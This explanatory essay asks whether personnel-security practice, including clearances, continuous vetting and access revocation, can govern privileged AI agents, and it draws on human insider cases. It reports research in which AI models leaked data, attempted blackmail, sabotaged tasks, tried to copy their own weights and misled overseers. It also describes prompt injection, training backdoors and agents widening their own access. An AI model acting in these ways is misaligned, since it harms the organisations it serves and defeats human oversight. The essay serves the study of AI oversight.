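# Continuous vetting and revocation of access for privileged AI agents inside organizations

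## What is a privileged AI agent, and why compare it with a trusted employee?

A privileged AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and holds credentials that let it change or expose an organization's code, systems or data. Companies and government agencies use such agents to write and release software, search internal records and operate live services. Until recently, only people and conventional programs did this work. Organizations vetted the people with background checks before hiring. US government staff who handle secrets also undergo automated checks for as long as they hold access, which is called continuous vetting. Organizations restricted each conventional program to an account with a narrow set of permissions.

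An agent fits neither tradition well. It runs on an account, as a program does, but it gets a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, as an employee would. This is a reason to ask how much of the practice of vetting people and taking away their access would work on agents.

### How an agent comes to hold access

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and take action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". To run an agent, a program sends a language model the user's instructions and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The program runs the tool named in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and calls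 the model again, repeating this loop until the task is finished. The agent's behavior therefore depends on its model, instructions, tools, memory and permissions, which together are called the agent configuration. The full record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory.

Take a coding agent at a software company. The company keeps its source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. With permission to read, the agent can copy the code, along with any passwords that a careless developer left in it. With permission to write, it can propose changes on a separate branch, where they affect nobody until a reviewer accepts them. Permission to merge lets it put changes into the main version, on which all the other developers build, and permission to deploy lets it put that version onto the servers that customers use. An agent with all four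 can take a change from first draft to live service without any human looking at it. This is no exotic case. NIST's cybersecurity center, in NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers "deploy code to production" as its example of what agents do beyond generating text. (The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper wrote "AI".)

To do any of this, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that identifies it to a system. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, treats most of the usual ways of supplying one as bad habits. A user may give the agent a personal login. A developer may run the agent on a laptop under the developer's own account, so that the agent can open whatever the developer can open. Or the agent may carry a long-lived API key, a fixed string that a service accepts from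 anyone who presents it. Such keys often grant broad access, and people leave them in configuration files and logs.

An organization can use either of two better arrangements, or combine them. In delegation, the user authorizes the agent to act on the user's behalf, and the system issues a separate token with its own limits. In the other arrangement, the agent has its own identity, often called a service account, with its own credentials and permissions and a recorded link to the person or system that operates it. If the coding agent instead merges a faulty change under a developer's login, the log shows the developer's name, and the company cannot cut off the agent's access without cutting off the developer's too.

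Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, cite estimates that large organizations have more than 80 machine identities for every human one. These estimates count all automated services, not only agents.

### Insider risk, eligibility and access

Insider risk is the risk that someone or something with authorized access causes harm with it, on purpose or not. The usual US definition covers much more than spying. The *National Insider Threat Policy* (2012), which applies to federal agencies that handle classified information, describes the threat as insiders harming the country's security through their access, "wittingly or unwittingly". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes the employee who ignores security updates and the one who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. Britain's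 personnel security authority long reserved the word "insider" for people who exploited their access or meant to, but in 2023 it extended the term to anyone who has or had authorized access or knowledge, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025).

The word "unwittingly" matters for AI agents because it means that access and harm are enough to make something an insider incident. If a coding agent wipes a customer database after the model misreads an instruction, that counts, whether or not the agent had intentions.

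US personnel security also separates two decisions that people often lump together as "having clearance". Eligibility is an official's judgement, made after an investigation, that a person may be trusted with information up to a certain level. Access is permission to see particular information, and it depends on the job. *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) requires both, so someone eligible for top-secret material still may not read a top-secret file without a need to know its contents. Agencies must keep the number of eligible people to the minimum, may not request eligibility beyond actual need, and must end access when the need ends. The order also permits a new investigation at any time while a person holds access. Losing eligibility ends all access, but an employee who changes jobs can lose access and remain eligible.

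A company that deploys an agent always makes an access decision, even if only by pasting in a key. It can do so without making an eligibility decision, which is a recorded judgement that this agent configuration is reliable enough for this class of work. In the federal rule for contractors with classified work, eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* describes a privileged user as one "authorized (and, therefore, trusted) to perform security-relevant functions" that ordinary users may not perform. A cleared employee is trusted on the basis of an investigation, but an agent may be authorized without any basis for trust.

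### Three views of the comparison

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to an eligibility regime for AI. Their policy memorandum comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, and the AI Policy Network. They call the insider risk from AI models in high-stakes government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. They reason that an insider has authorized access and takes actions that can do damage, deliberately or otherwise, and that AI models now meet both conditions. Models run on the US military's classified networks, and agents that staff build on its GenAI.mil platform may work with its most sensitive unclassified data. As evidence of damaging actions, they cite research in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy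 their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and misled their overseers. They match these behaviors to the categories that government manuals use for people, such as unauthorized disclosure and theft.

They recommend that the government adapt the measures it already applies to cleared staff. It would test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, define in advance which behaviors disqualify a model from access, and set procedures for containment, revocation and formal review. The government would confirm an agent's reliability throughout its service, whereas a buyer might otherwise check it only once, at purchase.

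Pistillo and colleagues concede that an agent that misbehaves in adversarial tests may not misbehave in deployment. Even if it did, their argument would show only that agents can do the same kinds of harm as employees in the same kinds of position, not that the same checks would catch them. Vetting a person draws on criminal records, debts and foreign contacts, and an agent has none of these. The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" describes the harms, so the case for borrowing personnel methods also needs an argument that those methods would detect a misbehaving agent.

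Martin and Mercer start from that difficulty. Paul Martin once headed Britain's personnel security authority, and Sarah Mercer researches AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. By their definition a human insider is a person whose potentially harmful conduct betrays an organization's trust, and they observe that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". They then propose one taxonomy for both kinds of insider, built on six variables:

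- intentionality, or how far the harmful act is deliberate
- external influence, or how far an outsider directs or manipulates the insider
- covertness, or how well the act is hidden
- timing, meaning whether the propensity to do harm arose before, during or after the insider's time in the organization
- access, or how much the insider can reach legitimately
- competence, or how capable the insider is of doing harm

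They also add vulnerability to manipulation, the ability to act on physical objects, and accountability. The scheme is useful because it separates cases that need different remedies. If a stranger hides an instruction in a bug report and the coding agent follows it and leaks a key, external influence is high, intentionality is low, and the problem began after deployment. If somebody planted a backdoor in the model during training, the problem began before deployment, and better screening of bug reports would not help.

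Martin and Mercer's model of protection has three parts. Pre-trust measures come before access. For a person, these are identity checks, criminal records and an interview. For an AI system, they are evaluations and a review of its training data and its model card, which describes the model's purpose and test results. In-trust measures apply while access lasts and are nearly the same for people and AI systems. Both lists include access controls, automated monitoring, investigation of leads, and sanctions. Foundations are the governance, leadership and security culture that support these measures. Exit procedures are the only in-trust measure for people that has no AI counterpart in their comparison. Martin and Mercer find it implausible that an AI system could keep causing harm after its removal, as a resentful former employee can. That conclusion seems hasty, since an agent's keys can remain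 valid after the agent is gone.

Martin and Mercer think the analogy is weakest on intent. People judge one another's trustworthiness by benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, and Martin and Mercer think the last three carry over to AI reasonably well. Benign intentions carry over less clearly, because training data and instructions shape whatever the system produces. They attribute misleading answers to statistical prediction rather than deceit, arguing that language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. It is not obvious that this helps a security officer, who needs to know whether a system will hide its actions and can leave open whether it is conscious. Their own earlier commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, was less guarded and cited findings that some existing models could already scheme. They also acknowledge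 that many personnel security practices have little empirical evidence behind them even for people, so an organization that copies those practices may be relying on untested customs.

Identity specialists, the engineers who manage accounts and permissions, instead ask which system is making a request, what it may do and who answers for it. Fisher and Galluzzo see the problems with agents as old account problems with established remedies: a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, and least privilege, meaning only the permissions that the task requires. These limits are attractive because they hold whatever causes an agent to misbehave, so nobody has to assess its character. A coding agent without access to the deployment system cannot deploy code, whether the model made a mistake, followed a stranger's hidden instruction or pursued a goal that nobody gave it.

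Specialists recognize the limits of this approach. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even a tightly limited agent may widen its own access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. They do not think that human approval of each request solves the problem, because users who see too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that a series of authorized steps can produce a result that no one approved. They conclude that agents need governance at least as demanding as that for privileged human users, which is close to the personnel view. A practical standard is still some way off, and the NCCoE project is still collecting comments. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept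 paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

These positions conflict less than their different terms make it seem. Limits on permissions cap the damage an agent can do, and they should come first because they don't depend on understanding the agent. But an agent whose job is to merge and deploy code can't do that job without dangerous permissions. Someone then has to judge whether the agent's specific configuration is trustworthy enough to hold those permissions, and regularly reassess that judgment.

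### The gap in the rules

US rules on insider threats mostly leave that judgement out, because their drafters had people in mind. The national policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to government resources, and the contractor rule covers "cleared contractor personnel". The 2017 defense authorization act, as quoted in the *NITAM Briefing Script* for federal awareness training, refers to "a person who has, or once had, authorized access". The 1995 order's definition of an employee ends with a catch-all, but even that covers only "any other category of person" acting for an agency. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap, but note that not every framework has it.

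The national policy partly closes this gap by requiring agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks. That monitoring could detect an agent working under an employee's login, though it would attribute the activity to the employee. Replacing "person" with "entity" throughout the rules would not be enough, because the 1995 order makes access conditional on a signed nondisclosure agreement and on consent to searches of financial and travel records. Those conditions mean nothing for software, so someone would have to devise equivalents.

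The latest federal guidance on insider threats does not compare AI agents with trusted employees. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), several security executives say that insider risk now extends to AI agents and machine accounts. Some of them work for companies that sell identity software and would benefit from a wider definition, but they are right that the guide omits this risk.

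### Where agents and employees differ

How far personnel practice can fill the gap depends on how agents differ from employees. A company can run a thousand copies of the same agent configuration at once, so a fault in one copy is evidence about all of them, unlike a fault recorded in one employee's personnel file. A new model version or tool also produces a different configuration, and a clean record under the old one may be weak evidence about the new one.

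Agents also work much faster than people. A reviewer who learns of an employee's debts the next morning may still have time to act, but the same delay may be far too long for an agent that can merge and deploy code in minutes. Speed also helps the reviewer. Martin and Mercer suggest that an organization with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, much less time than it takes to form a sound view of a person.

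Motive is harder to compare. Investigators look for money trouble, grievances and divided loyalties in employees because these sometimes precede betrayal. An agent has no salary or career, so it lacks these warning signs and the fear of punishment that restrains many people.

Activity logs seem to make an agent easier to oversee than an employee, because an organization can keep the whole trajectory of every run, and no employer has such a record of its staff. But Booth and colleagues list how to make these logs tamper-proof as an open question, and Martin and Mercer caution that the reasoning a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same defect.

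## How does continuous vetting of people work, and has it done better than periodic checks?

The US government long investigated people closely before granting them a security clearance, then again years later. Automated checks have replaced the later investigation, searching official and commercial records on cleared staff for as long as they stay eligible. Officials now learn about arrests and unpaid debts much sooner, but it is much less clear that the change has prevented any leaks or espionage.

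### Reinvestigation every five or ten years

A periodic reinvestigation was a background investigation repeated at a fixed interval. According to the Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013), the interval was five years for a Top Secret clearance, ten for Secret and fifteen for Confidential. Investigations for Secret consisted mostly of record checks, while Top Secret required a much fuller investigation. In fiscal 2014 an initial Top Secret investigation cost $3,959, compared with $210 for the Secret version for soldiers and contractors.

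Between investigations, the department learned of problems only when someone reported them. It received about 45,000 incident reports a year on about 4.6 million cleared people, including reports of bankruptcies, drunk-driving arrests and security violations. Most were self-reported. Someone with a Secret clearance who didn't disclose an arrest in the second year might not be asked about it for another eight years.

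Delays lengthened the gaps between checks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies became less and less likely to finish reinvestigations on time between 2012 and 2016. *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, a study by Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) at the research organization RAND, reports that about 156,000 reinvestigations were waiting by 2016. In January 2017 the Defense Department, which was short of investigators, extended the interval between reinvestigations for Top Secret clearances from five years to six to relieve the backlog.

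### The Navy Yard shooting

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, entered the Washington Navy Yard on a valid pass and killed 12 people. Department of Defense reviewers who examined his history found failures at almost every stage.

The trouble began with the original investigation in 2007, when Alexis told an interviewer that a 2004 arrest in Seattle had followed a quarrel that ended with "deflating the tires" of another man's car. Alexis had shot out the tires with a pistol, but the investigators never obtained the police report. Navy officials granted the clearance in 2008 on condition that Alexis seek financial counseling and settle outstanding debts, but nobody was responsible for checking whether this happened.

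While serving in the Navy, Alexis was arrested twice more, once again in an incident involving a gun, and was formally punished for misconduct. His Navy command entered none of this in the clearance database. When the reviewers asked why, a Navy official replied, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt." In August 2013, weeks before the shooting, his civilian employer temporarily suspended his access because of erratic behavior, but it did not report this either. Under the ten-year schedule, his next investigation was due in about 2017.

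The reviewers thought that no single event gave much warning, but that the overall pattern would have concerned any investigator who saw all of it. They recommended a continuous evaluation program for everyone with a clearance and a center to combine reports from different offices.

Automated criminal checks might well have caught the two later arrests, but they could not have corrected a misleading interview from 2007 or found the employer's observations from August 2013, which were not in any database. The reviewers warned that the clearance process is not "equipped or designed to prevent the kind of violence" that Alexis committed. The shooting exposed gaps in the system, but it is a weak example of an attack that continuous vetting would have stopped.

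### From pilot projects to Trusted Workforce 2.0

By the time of the shooting, a 2008 executive order had already made everyone with access to classified information subject to continuous evaluation, the earlier name for continuous vetting. A Defense Department research center had also built a tool for the purpose, the Automated Continuing Evaluation System (ACES), which could search more than 40 government and commercial databases, but the government had not decided to use it on a large scale.

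After the shooting, President Obama ordered a 120-day review of clearance procedures, according to the White House's *Progress on Security and Suitability*. ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014) says that the review praised an Army trial of ACES and that the government planned to extend the checks to another 100,000 people by October 2014. By December 2016 the Defense Department had enrolled 500,000 people, but GAO still described the likely effects on reinvestigations and resources as unknown.

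The push to abolish periodic reinvestigations was driven at least as much by delays as by security concerns. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) gives the official history. It comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that runs vetting reform across the government. A 2015 data breach cut capacity at the Office of Personnel Management, which then did most background investigations, and by 2018 the office had about 725,000 open cases. That year the council launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 to speed up vetting, simplify its rules and replace periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. Most investigations moved to a new Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

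Enrollment started in fiscal 2020. By October 2021 the Department of Defense had enrolled all of its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, and the council reports that the rest of the national security workforce followed by the end of 2022. GAO has since noted that inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported problems with enrollment there, so enrollment may not have been quite complete. In 2024 the council extended the program to public trust posts, which carry responsibility but no access to classified information.

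Agencies still scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025, years after most of their staff had joined continuous vetting. By the spring of 2026, the quarterly number had fallen to 73. At the end of June, DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, though it is still finishing those already ordered. These figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026.

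According to the same report, 78% of everyone due to join has been enrolled. The figure is 54% for people in public trust posts, all of whom were supposed to be enrolled by September 2025. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

### How a record becomes a decision

The process begins when an agency enrolls a person in one of two systems. DCSA runs one, called Mirador, for the Defense Department and many other agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances across the government, offers the other. From then on, software compares the person's details with outside records. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* names seven categories of check. It does not define them, but public cases and earlier pilots suggest what most of them can turn up:

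- criminal activity, such as an arrest or an outstanding warrant
- terrorism, such as an open investigation into links with a terrorist group
- financial activity, meaning suspicious transactions
- credit, such as a run of missed payments
- foreign travel
- public records, such as bankruptcies, liens and court judgments
- eligibility, presumably the record of clearance decisions about the person

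Not everyone is subject to all seven checks. The program began with criminal and terrorism checks, and DCSA's *NBIS CV One Sheet* (2022) describes checks on financial activity and foreign travel as additions that would make reinvestigations unnecessary. Public trust positions are only now moving to that fuller version.

Luckey and colleagues use an example to show why the later steps matter. An employee misses several credit card payments in a row. The credit check matches the record to the employee and produces an alert, which means only that someone should look at the record. DCSA staff then validate the alert by deciding whether it is genuine and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts, which may include asking the employee. Suppose they learn that a child fell ill and the family could not keep up with the hospital bills. The case then goes to an adjudicator, who weighs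 the facts under written national guidelines and decides whether the employee should remain eligible.

DCSA may help the employee deal with the problem, for instance through a repayment plan, and leave the clearance in place. It may instead suspend access while the facts are unclear, or revoke the clearance. In the hospital case, the first outcome seems likely. It would also be good for the government, because an employee with a repayment plan is a smaller risk than one hiding a debt.

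In continuous vetting, only the search for records is continuous. Once an alert appears, progress on the case depends on how quickly people handle it. ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people whose records produce alerts. Follow-up on alerts is also adding to the agency's queue of investigations. Software adjudicates some simple cases, but the council's count of these for 2025, more than 102,000, includes only favorable decisions.

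### What still depends on a calendar or a colleague

The government kept a periodic step. Under DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026), contractor staff no longer undergo reinvestigation but must submit an updated personal questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. DCSA (2026) announced the change on May 19. People with a Secret clearance, who used to face reinvestigation every ten years, must now submit the form twice as often. The form can reveal matters that may not appear in any database, such as a new foreign relationship, but only if the person answers honestly.

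Self-reporting continues, as do reports from supervisors and coworkers. GAO defines continuous vetting to include automated checks, data from the person's own agency, and investigative steps prompted by a particular event. Reports from people cover what records miss. For example, people near Alexis knew he was complaining of voices and microwave attacks, which credit bureau records would not have shown.

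Human sources often don't report their concerns. The Navy Yard reviewers heard of managers who kept quiet because they did not want to ruin a career over something that might prove minor, or because they were protecting a friend. Luckey and colleagues also noted that relatives and neighbors had no central place to report a concern anonymously.

Continuous vetting checks people far more often than periodic reinvestigation did, but it uses less information. In a traditional Top Secret reinvestigation, an investigator talked to people who knew the employee, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Those interviews now generally take place only if something else has prompted them. Luckey and colleagues describe continuous evaluation as drawing on a subset, sometimes an insufficient one, of the information in a full investigation.

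### What the pilots found

The Army trial that impressed the White House reviewers is the most concrete evidence that people were failing to report trouble. The Army ran ACES on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. The Department of Defense gives the fullest account of what followed:

| Stage | People | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 3,370 | 100% |
| Had unreported derogatory information | 731 | 21.7% |
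| Underwent reinvestigation as a result | 176 | 5.2% |
| Had serious derogatory information | 99 | 2.9% |
| Lost their clearance | 55 | 1.6% |
| Had their access suspended | 44 | 1.3% |

More than one in five people had something on record that the Army should have heard about but hadn't, a serious failure for a system that relied on self-reporting. However, about six in seven of these people turned out to have nothing serious against them.

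The trial could not show that continuous checks work better than reinvestigation, because it had no comparison group. Some of the 99 serious cases might have been found at the next scheduled investigation or reported by a colleague. The trial also measured only loss of access, so it is unknown how many of the 99 people would ever have done any harm.

The numbers are a little uncertain. Luckey and colleagues describe a 2012 Army pilot program that seems to be the same one, but they report a random sample of 4,000, with 35 revocations and 18 people who kept their access on conditions. The two accounts may count cases at different stages. In both, roughly 1 to 2% of those checked lost their clearance.

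In a 2012 pilot, the Defense Department compared the two methods on contractor staff. The ACES-based approach detected 35 cases that the traditional Top Secret investigation missed, but missed 23 that the traditional investigation detected. Luckey and colleagues do not say how many cases both methods caught, so a detection rate can't be calculated, but the result suggests that each method finds a good deal that the other does not. An earlier comparison on Navy personnel also had mixed results. ACES was faster and cheaper, and in many instances it found problems at a similar rate, but in others the traditional checks found more.

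These results are good evidence for using both methods together. The Defense Department originally described ACES as a supplement to existing reviews, but the government then replaced reinvestigation with continuous checks. The pilots provide much weaker evidence for that change.

### RAND's assessment and the question of cost

In a RAND study, Luckey and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed more than a dozen experts, but did not test continuous evaluation themselves. They concluded that the effectiveness of the programs was still "somewhat obscure", mainly because the government had not published most of its results. Pentagon staff told them that success was hard to measure because the pilots had dealt with perceived threats rather than actual ones. Data on real insiders are scarce and often secret.

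Luckey and colleagues were more confident about the financial savings. Commercial monitoring services quoted them between $0.20 and $5 per employee per month. At the top price, monitoring one person for 25 years costs $1,500. Someone with a Top Secret clearance would undergo four reinvestigations in that time at $5,596 each, or about $22,400 in all. For a Secret clearance, monitoring at the top price costs more than periodic checks, because two reinvestigations at roughly $430 each total less than $900. Across all clearance holders, they estimated a net saving of almost $28 billion over 25 years.

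Their estimate leaves out the cost of investigating people who trigger alerts, a large omission, but the conclusion about Top Secret clearances probably still holds. In the Army trial, about one person in twenty needed a reinvestigation. If the same share needed one every year, at the full Top Secret price, this would add about $7,000 per person over 25 years, and continuous checks would still be about $14,000 cheaper. For Secret clearances, continuous checks were already poor value, and the added expense makes them worse value unless earlier discovery is worth paying for.

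Luckey and colleagues also argue that continuous vetting may be less intrusive, since it uses the same kinds of data as before and only people with alerts receive closer scrutiny. This argument is fair for interviews but less convincing for records, because the government now searches everyone's records continuously rather than once or twice a decade.

### Problems found three or seven years earlier

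The main official claim for continuous vetting is that it finds problems sooner. In its progress report for the last quarter of 2025, the Performance Accountability Council cites a DCSA estimate that continuous vetting identifies problematic behavior three years earlier for high-risk positions (roughly Top Secret clearances under the new tiers) and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones (roughly Secret).

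DCSA's public examples suggest that it judges how early an alert is by comparing it with the next reinvestigation. William Lietzau, then its director, told reporters about an employee with an outstanding warrant for attempted murder, in Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). DCSA had received and validated the alert five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation. In another case, an alert three days after enrollment concerned someone under investigation for ties to a terrorist organization, which a reinvestigation might not have revealed for eight years.

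Any security officer would want to know about both cases at once. But measuring from the next scheduled check assumes that nobody would have told the department before then, and that the check would have found the problem. In the terrorism case, some authority was already investigating the employee and might have warned the employer itself.

If the estimate works this way, it depends mostly on how long the old intervals were. If misconduct is equally likely at any time, a check every six years means an average wait of three years, which matches the official figure for Top Secret. A check every ten years means an average wait of five years, but the official figure is seven. Late reinvestigations might explain the difference, as might many alerts on people who had only recently passed an investigation. The council doesn't give its method, so we can't tell. Almost any daily check, even one that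 missed most of what mattered, would score well on this measure against a check done once a decade.

The claim's wording has also become stronger. In January 2025 the Performance Accountability Council wrote that the government was collecting "potentially adverse information" three and seven years faster. A year later, the claim was about identifying "problematic behavior" instead. The earlier wording is safer because an alert is not yet a confirmed problem.

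It is still reasonable to believe that officials now learn about many arrests and debts years sooner. Concluding that this reduces betrayals would require evidence that people who go on to betray secrets first leave traces in these databases, and that officials act on those traces in time. Some insiders leave no traces. Someone who leaks on principle, as Edward Snowden did at the National Security Agency, may have clean credit and no arrests. Luckey and colleagues add that a careful insider could stay below the levels that trigger an alert. Because serious betrayals are rare and often discovered years later, even a large improvement would be hard to see in the statistics.

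### What GAO found in the data

If outcomes are too rare to count, the next best evidence would be how quickly the government acts on an alert. ODNI requires agencies to report the average time to validate an alert and the average time to remove a person's access after a validated alert. These are the right measures, because early warning is of little use while the person still has access.

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) tested whether such figures were reliable by comparing 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported for April to June 2024 with the agencies' own case records. It found 39% inaccurate and another 24% incomplete. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50%. The continuous vetting statistics were worse, with 86% inaccurate or incomplete.

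That last percentage is based on at most 14 figures, from two measures at seven agencies. The agencies were not a random sample, although they report on more than 90% of all clearance holders. The auditors did not examine the arrest and credit records that produce alerts, so their finding doesn't show whether the alerts are right. It does show a serious gap in the government's knowledge of its own performance, because nobody can tell from these data how long a person with a validated alert typically keeps access to secrets.

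Similar errors in DCSA's published figures had already made the clearance process look faster than it was. From fiscal 2020, the agency calculated average clearance times in a way that left out too many slow cases. It corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward.

More seriously, ODNI has made little use of the figures. Its officials told the auditors that they used only the timeliness data to assess progress toward their goals. GAO recommended that ODNI set up a process for checking the data and issue guidance to the agencies that supply them. ODNI neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations outright, but objected that it lacked the expertise to carry out audits and traditionally had no power to enforce its guidance. The Performance Accountability Council has since promised that ODNI will address the recommendations.

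## What do insider cases show about warning signs and the removal of access?

Court records and official reviews show how long a few individuals kept their access after a warning, sometimes to the minute. Government statistics do not include this interval. The people in these cases ran computer systems or wrote the software for them, so they could reach far more than most employees could. In several cases, a colleague or customer noticed trouble before the worst of the harm, but the organization did nothing or removed only some of the person's access.

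### Warnings that led to no decision

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to a classified network that held intelligence reports, most of them unrelated to his work. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, in online chat groups.

Jack Teixeira's colleagues noticed that he was reading intelligence he didn't need. In September 2022 one of them saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. In October his supervisors told him to stop his deep dives into intelligence reports. In January 2023 another colleague saw him viewing intelligence again. Supervisors recorded these incidents in memos, but he kept his access until shortly before the FBI arrested him that April.

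The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, found that several people in the unit each knew part of this. A smaller group knew most of it and withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought telling those officials everything might have shortened the leak by months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and in November 2024 a federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

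Teixeira was presumably under continuous vetting throughout the leak, since the Defense Department had finished enrolling its clearance holders by then. But a search of outside records could not find the useful warning signs, which a few people in his own unit remembered or had recorded in memos.

Edward Snowden had wider technical access as a system administrator for a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. A private firm had reinvestigated him in 2011. According to a federal review that The Wall Street Journal described in 2013, the investigators did not verify his account of an earlier security violation and got little information from anyone but his mother and girlfriend.

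According to the House intelligence committee's 2016 review, Edward Snowden began copying documents in bulk in the summer of 2012, a few weeks after he quarreled with managers over a software update. He continued for months, moved to another contractor in 2013, and still had access when he flew to Hong Kong that May. Snowden rejects the committee's portrait of him as a disgruntled employee and says he acted to expose unlawful surveillance. An appeals court later ruled that one program he revealed, the bulk collection of phone records, went beyond what the law allowed. He lives in Russia, and no US court has tried him.

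A better reinvestigation might have raised doubts about Snowden, but it's hard to imagine an official withdrawing his clearance over one old violation and an argument about software. His copying and Teixeira's notes were much stronger signs because they were part of the harmful acts. In both cases the best evidence was how the person used their access, which a periodic reinvestigation would be very unlikely to catch.

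### Access removed only in part

The CIA acted on its doubts about Joshua Schulte. He wrote hacking tools for the agency and had administrator rights on the network where his unit developed them. In 2016, managers moved him to another branch after he feuded with a colleague. Schulte then used his administrator rights to regain control of a project. His managers found out, warned him and took those rights away.

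They missed Schulte's administrator access to one of the servers, and within days he used it to copy the unit's archive of tools. The CIA learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material in March 2017. Schulte had resigned four months earlier. A CIA task force found that staff in the unit had shared administrator passwords, which makes it hard both to shut one person out and to tell who did what. In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse material.

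The CIA had more reason to worry about Schulte than the Air Force had about Teixeira, since it had already caught him misusing his privileges. But it responded in a way that showed him his managers no longer trusted him, while leaving him able to do serious damage. In a case like that, removing only some of a person's access may be worse than removing none, because it gives them a grievance and they can still act on it.

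Similar oversights were common well before Schulte. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. In one case, an organization fired a system administrator and disabled his account at once, but it forgot to close his remote connection through the firewall and did not change the master account password, which he knew. He got back in after business hours and took the system down for three days.

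Another employer let an unhappy technician keep his email access as a paying customer after he resigned. Several weeks later, he used false accounts he had created to change the company's administrative passwords and delete its billing system. The employer could not have removed those accounts by going through a list of the ones it had issued to him. Dawn Cappelli, who co-wrote the study, told PropertyCasualty360 (2005) that some organizations never disable a departing employee's access, while others try but leave "that one access control gap that was overlooked".

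### The Akhter brothers

The timing of access removal can matter as much as its completeness. The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked as engineers at Opexus, a Washington company whose software more than 45 federal agencies use. Their jobs gave them access to the systems in which those agencies handle audits, investigations and Freedom of Information Act requests. Opexus stored some agencies' data on its own servers.

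Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers. Opexus says it ran seven-year background checks before hiring them in 2023 and 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. The pleas were more than eight years old by then, too old for those checks to cover, but a web search for either name would have found them. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. That would have covered the pleas when the brothers were hired, but counting from the date of the pleas, it would miss them now.

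Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says the warning came from a customer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, after Opexus asked Sohaib to work with its inspector general. The agency required its own background check, found the brothers' records and told the security chief at Opexus that it considered both men insider threats. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that he would get certain clearances, but that they never came through and the company kept moving him from task to task as a result. If that is right, he had access to government data for almost 11 months without a decision on his eligibility.

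The brothers were misusing their access before anyone fired them. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Sohaib looked it up in the agency's database and handed it over, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges*. Opexus dismissed both men in an online meeting on February 18. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times, all approximate:

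| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus fires both brothers and disables Sohaib's remote connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb tells him that his own connection still works |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a live Department of Homeland Security database |
| 5:52 p.m. | The number of deleted databases reaches about 96 |
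| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

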